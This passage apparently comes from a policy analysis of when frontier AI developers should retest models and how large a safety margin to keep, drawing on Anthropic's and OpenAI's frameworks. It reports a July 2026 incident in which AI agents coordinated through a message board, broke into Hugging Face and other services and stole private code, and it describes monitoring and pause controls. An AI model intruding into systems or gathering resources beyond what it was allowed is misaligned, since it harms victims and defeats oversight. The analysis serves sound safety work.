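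Under the same policy, Anthropic would retest a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the policy's 2024 revision, quotes both triggers.

Anthropic found these rules hard to follow. It completed one round of tests three days late, and then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy also called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, but Anthropic says its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and choosing the best. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee wrote that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but that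 this didn't matter because the models were far enough from the thresholds. Part of the margin had therefore made up for weak testing, which left less of it to cover growth in capability.

By 2025, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use models. It measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure, so the second trigger doesn't adjust when research speeds up. Suppose a fourfold increase in compute normally took six months. If progress doubled in speed, the compute trigger would come after three months, but the calendar trigger would still come after six, when twice as much progress as usual would have accumulated.

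Neither trigger appears in the main sections of version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned goals or automated research. These are deadlines for publishing an analysis, and 30 days is a long time when an actor's capability can grow in hours. The July attack took less than a week from the launch of the agents to the theft of private code.

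OpenAI's framework calls for an assessment of new frontier models, significant new agents (including those used only inside the company), and updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also calls for one when a change makes an earlier assessment inapplicable, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant features. OpenAI watches for better ways of using models and reassesses its tests "as needed" rather than at a fixed interval.

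The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may also contain such rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes the safety and security framework that the company maintains under the code, but a company's summary can't settle whether the code requires a margin or a retest. Anyone checking compliance needs the text of the code and the company's full framework.

### Triggers that follow the actor

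OpenAI's event triggers mostly concern what a developer gives a model. An actor that grows along a pathway also acquires things for itself, so the analyst should add triggers based on its own resources:

| What changes | When to test again | What the developer can see on its own machines | What it can see once the model runs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget used | The actor passes the largest budget in the test | Total use, if it can connect separate sessions | Nothing |
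| Funds held | The actor could pay for a tenfold larger budget | Only payments that appear in the agent's activity | Nothing, though banks and exchanges may see transfers |
| Persistent memory | The agent keeps notes or tools for longer than the test lasted | Everything it stores itself, but only part of what a customer stores | Nothing |
| Number of linked copies | More agents share findings than in the test | Shared accounts, files and services | Nothing, though cloud providers may see the machines |
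| New access | The agent obtains internet access, a password or a new kind of tool | Use of its own network and tools | Nothing, unless a victim reports an intrusion |

A trigger must come early enough for the developer to finish the test. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish testing and make the resulting decision within about a month. Suppose the actor in the margin example could increase its token budget tenfold in that month. It would gain 5 steps during the test, so testing must start when its projected score reaches 15, at about 250 million tokens. Waiting until the score reached 20, at 2.5 billion tokens, would be too late.

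A developer that can pause the actor during the test doesn't need this allowance. The Chinese news site IT Home reports that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

An observable change can still go unnoticed. In July, the agents' message board ran on one of OpenAI's own services, but OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on frontier models in internal use and on large training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools.

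Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor customers' use of a model, and can restrict its features or limit access, may need a smaller margin. In the example, a developer that could reliably limit an actor to 100 million tokens and stop it from keeping tools or memory would need a margin of 5 steps. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, the developer can't enforce those limits or see when the actor passes them, so the margin must cover everything the actor could gain, which is 15 steps in the example. Anthropic's 2025 policy included some headroom for the theft or later modification of a model, but Anthropic called the size of these effects very difficult to estimate.

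### Testing during training and internal use

A test just before release comes too late if an actor's capability can start growing during training or internal use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models also broke into four other services.

OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. A model at the High level needs security controls during development, while most of its other safeguards must be ready before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It can also test a partly trained version (a checkpoint) if it forecasts a severe risk before release.

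OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. Acting on an uncertain result allowed a margin for error in its tests. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model over hacking concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

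On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI restarted preparations for large-scale training only after strengthening its controls, and resumed the large run on 28 August.

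The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour is short compared with the 35 hours the July agents took to get from their main message board to Hugging Face credentials, but an actor already inside another company's systems could do a lot in an hour.

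OpenAI took these steps after an incident and an alarming test result, without a preset trigger for retesting. It has since moved towards regular checks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models also continuously try to reach the internet from the training environment and to contact agents they should be isolated from. These attempts directly test two early bootstrapping steps from the July incident.

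Outside assessors now also have some access during development. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can examine checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and that METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research, one of the four firms, will have six people at OpenAI for only four months, so its work can't replace permanent triggers.

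### The cost of margins and retests

OpenAI's monitoring adds computing overhead. The company also says its new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and acknowledges that its safety requirements slow down releases.

A wide margin can require safeguards for models that don't need them. In the example, a 15-step margin requires safeguards at a score of 5. If nearly every useful model scored above 5, the test would no longer help the developer decide which models need more protection. The developer would also have a strong incentive to argue for a smaller margin.

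More frequent tests allow a smaller margin, but only if the tests stay as thorough. Suppose better software raises a model's score by one step a month, and each test takes a month. With six months between tests, the margin has to cover 7 steps of growth, and with three months it has to cover 4. If the more frequent tests were so rushed that they missed 3 steps of ability, the developer would again need a margin of 7, despite running twice as many tests. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests this is a realistic problem.

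It makes sense to spend more on measuring large gains directly before widening the margin to allow for them. At the highest price and the speed assumed earlier, ten runs of 1 billion tokens each would cost $12,000 and take about ten days in parallel. The developer would then have a measured score for a hundredfold gain in compute instead of the estimated 18, and could reserve the margin for tools, memory and access that it couldn't reproduce in the test.
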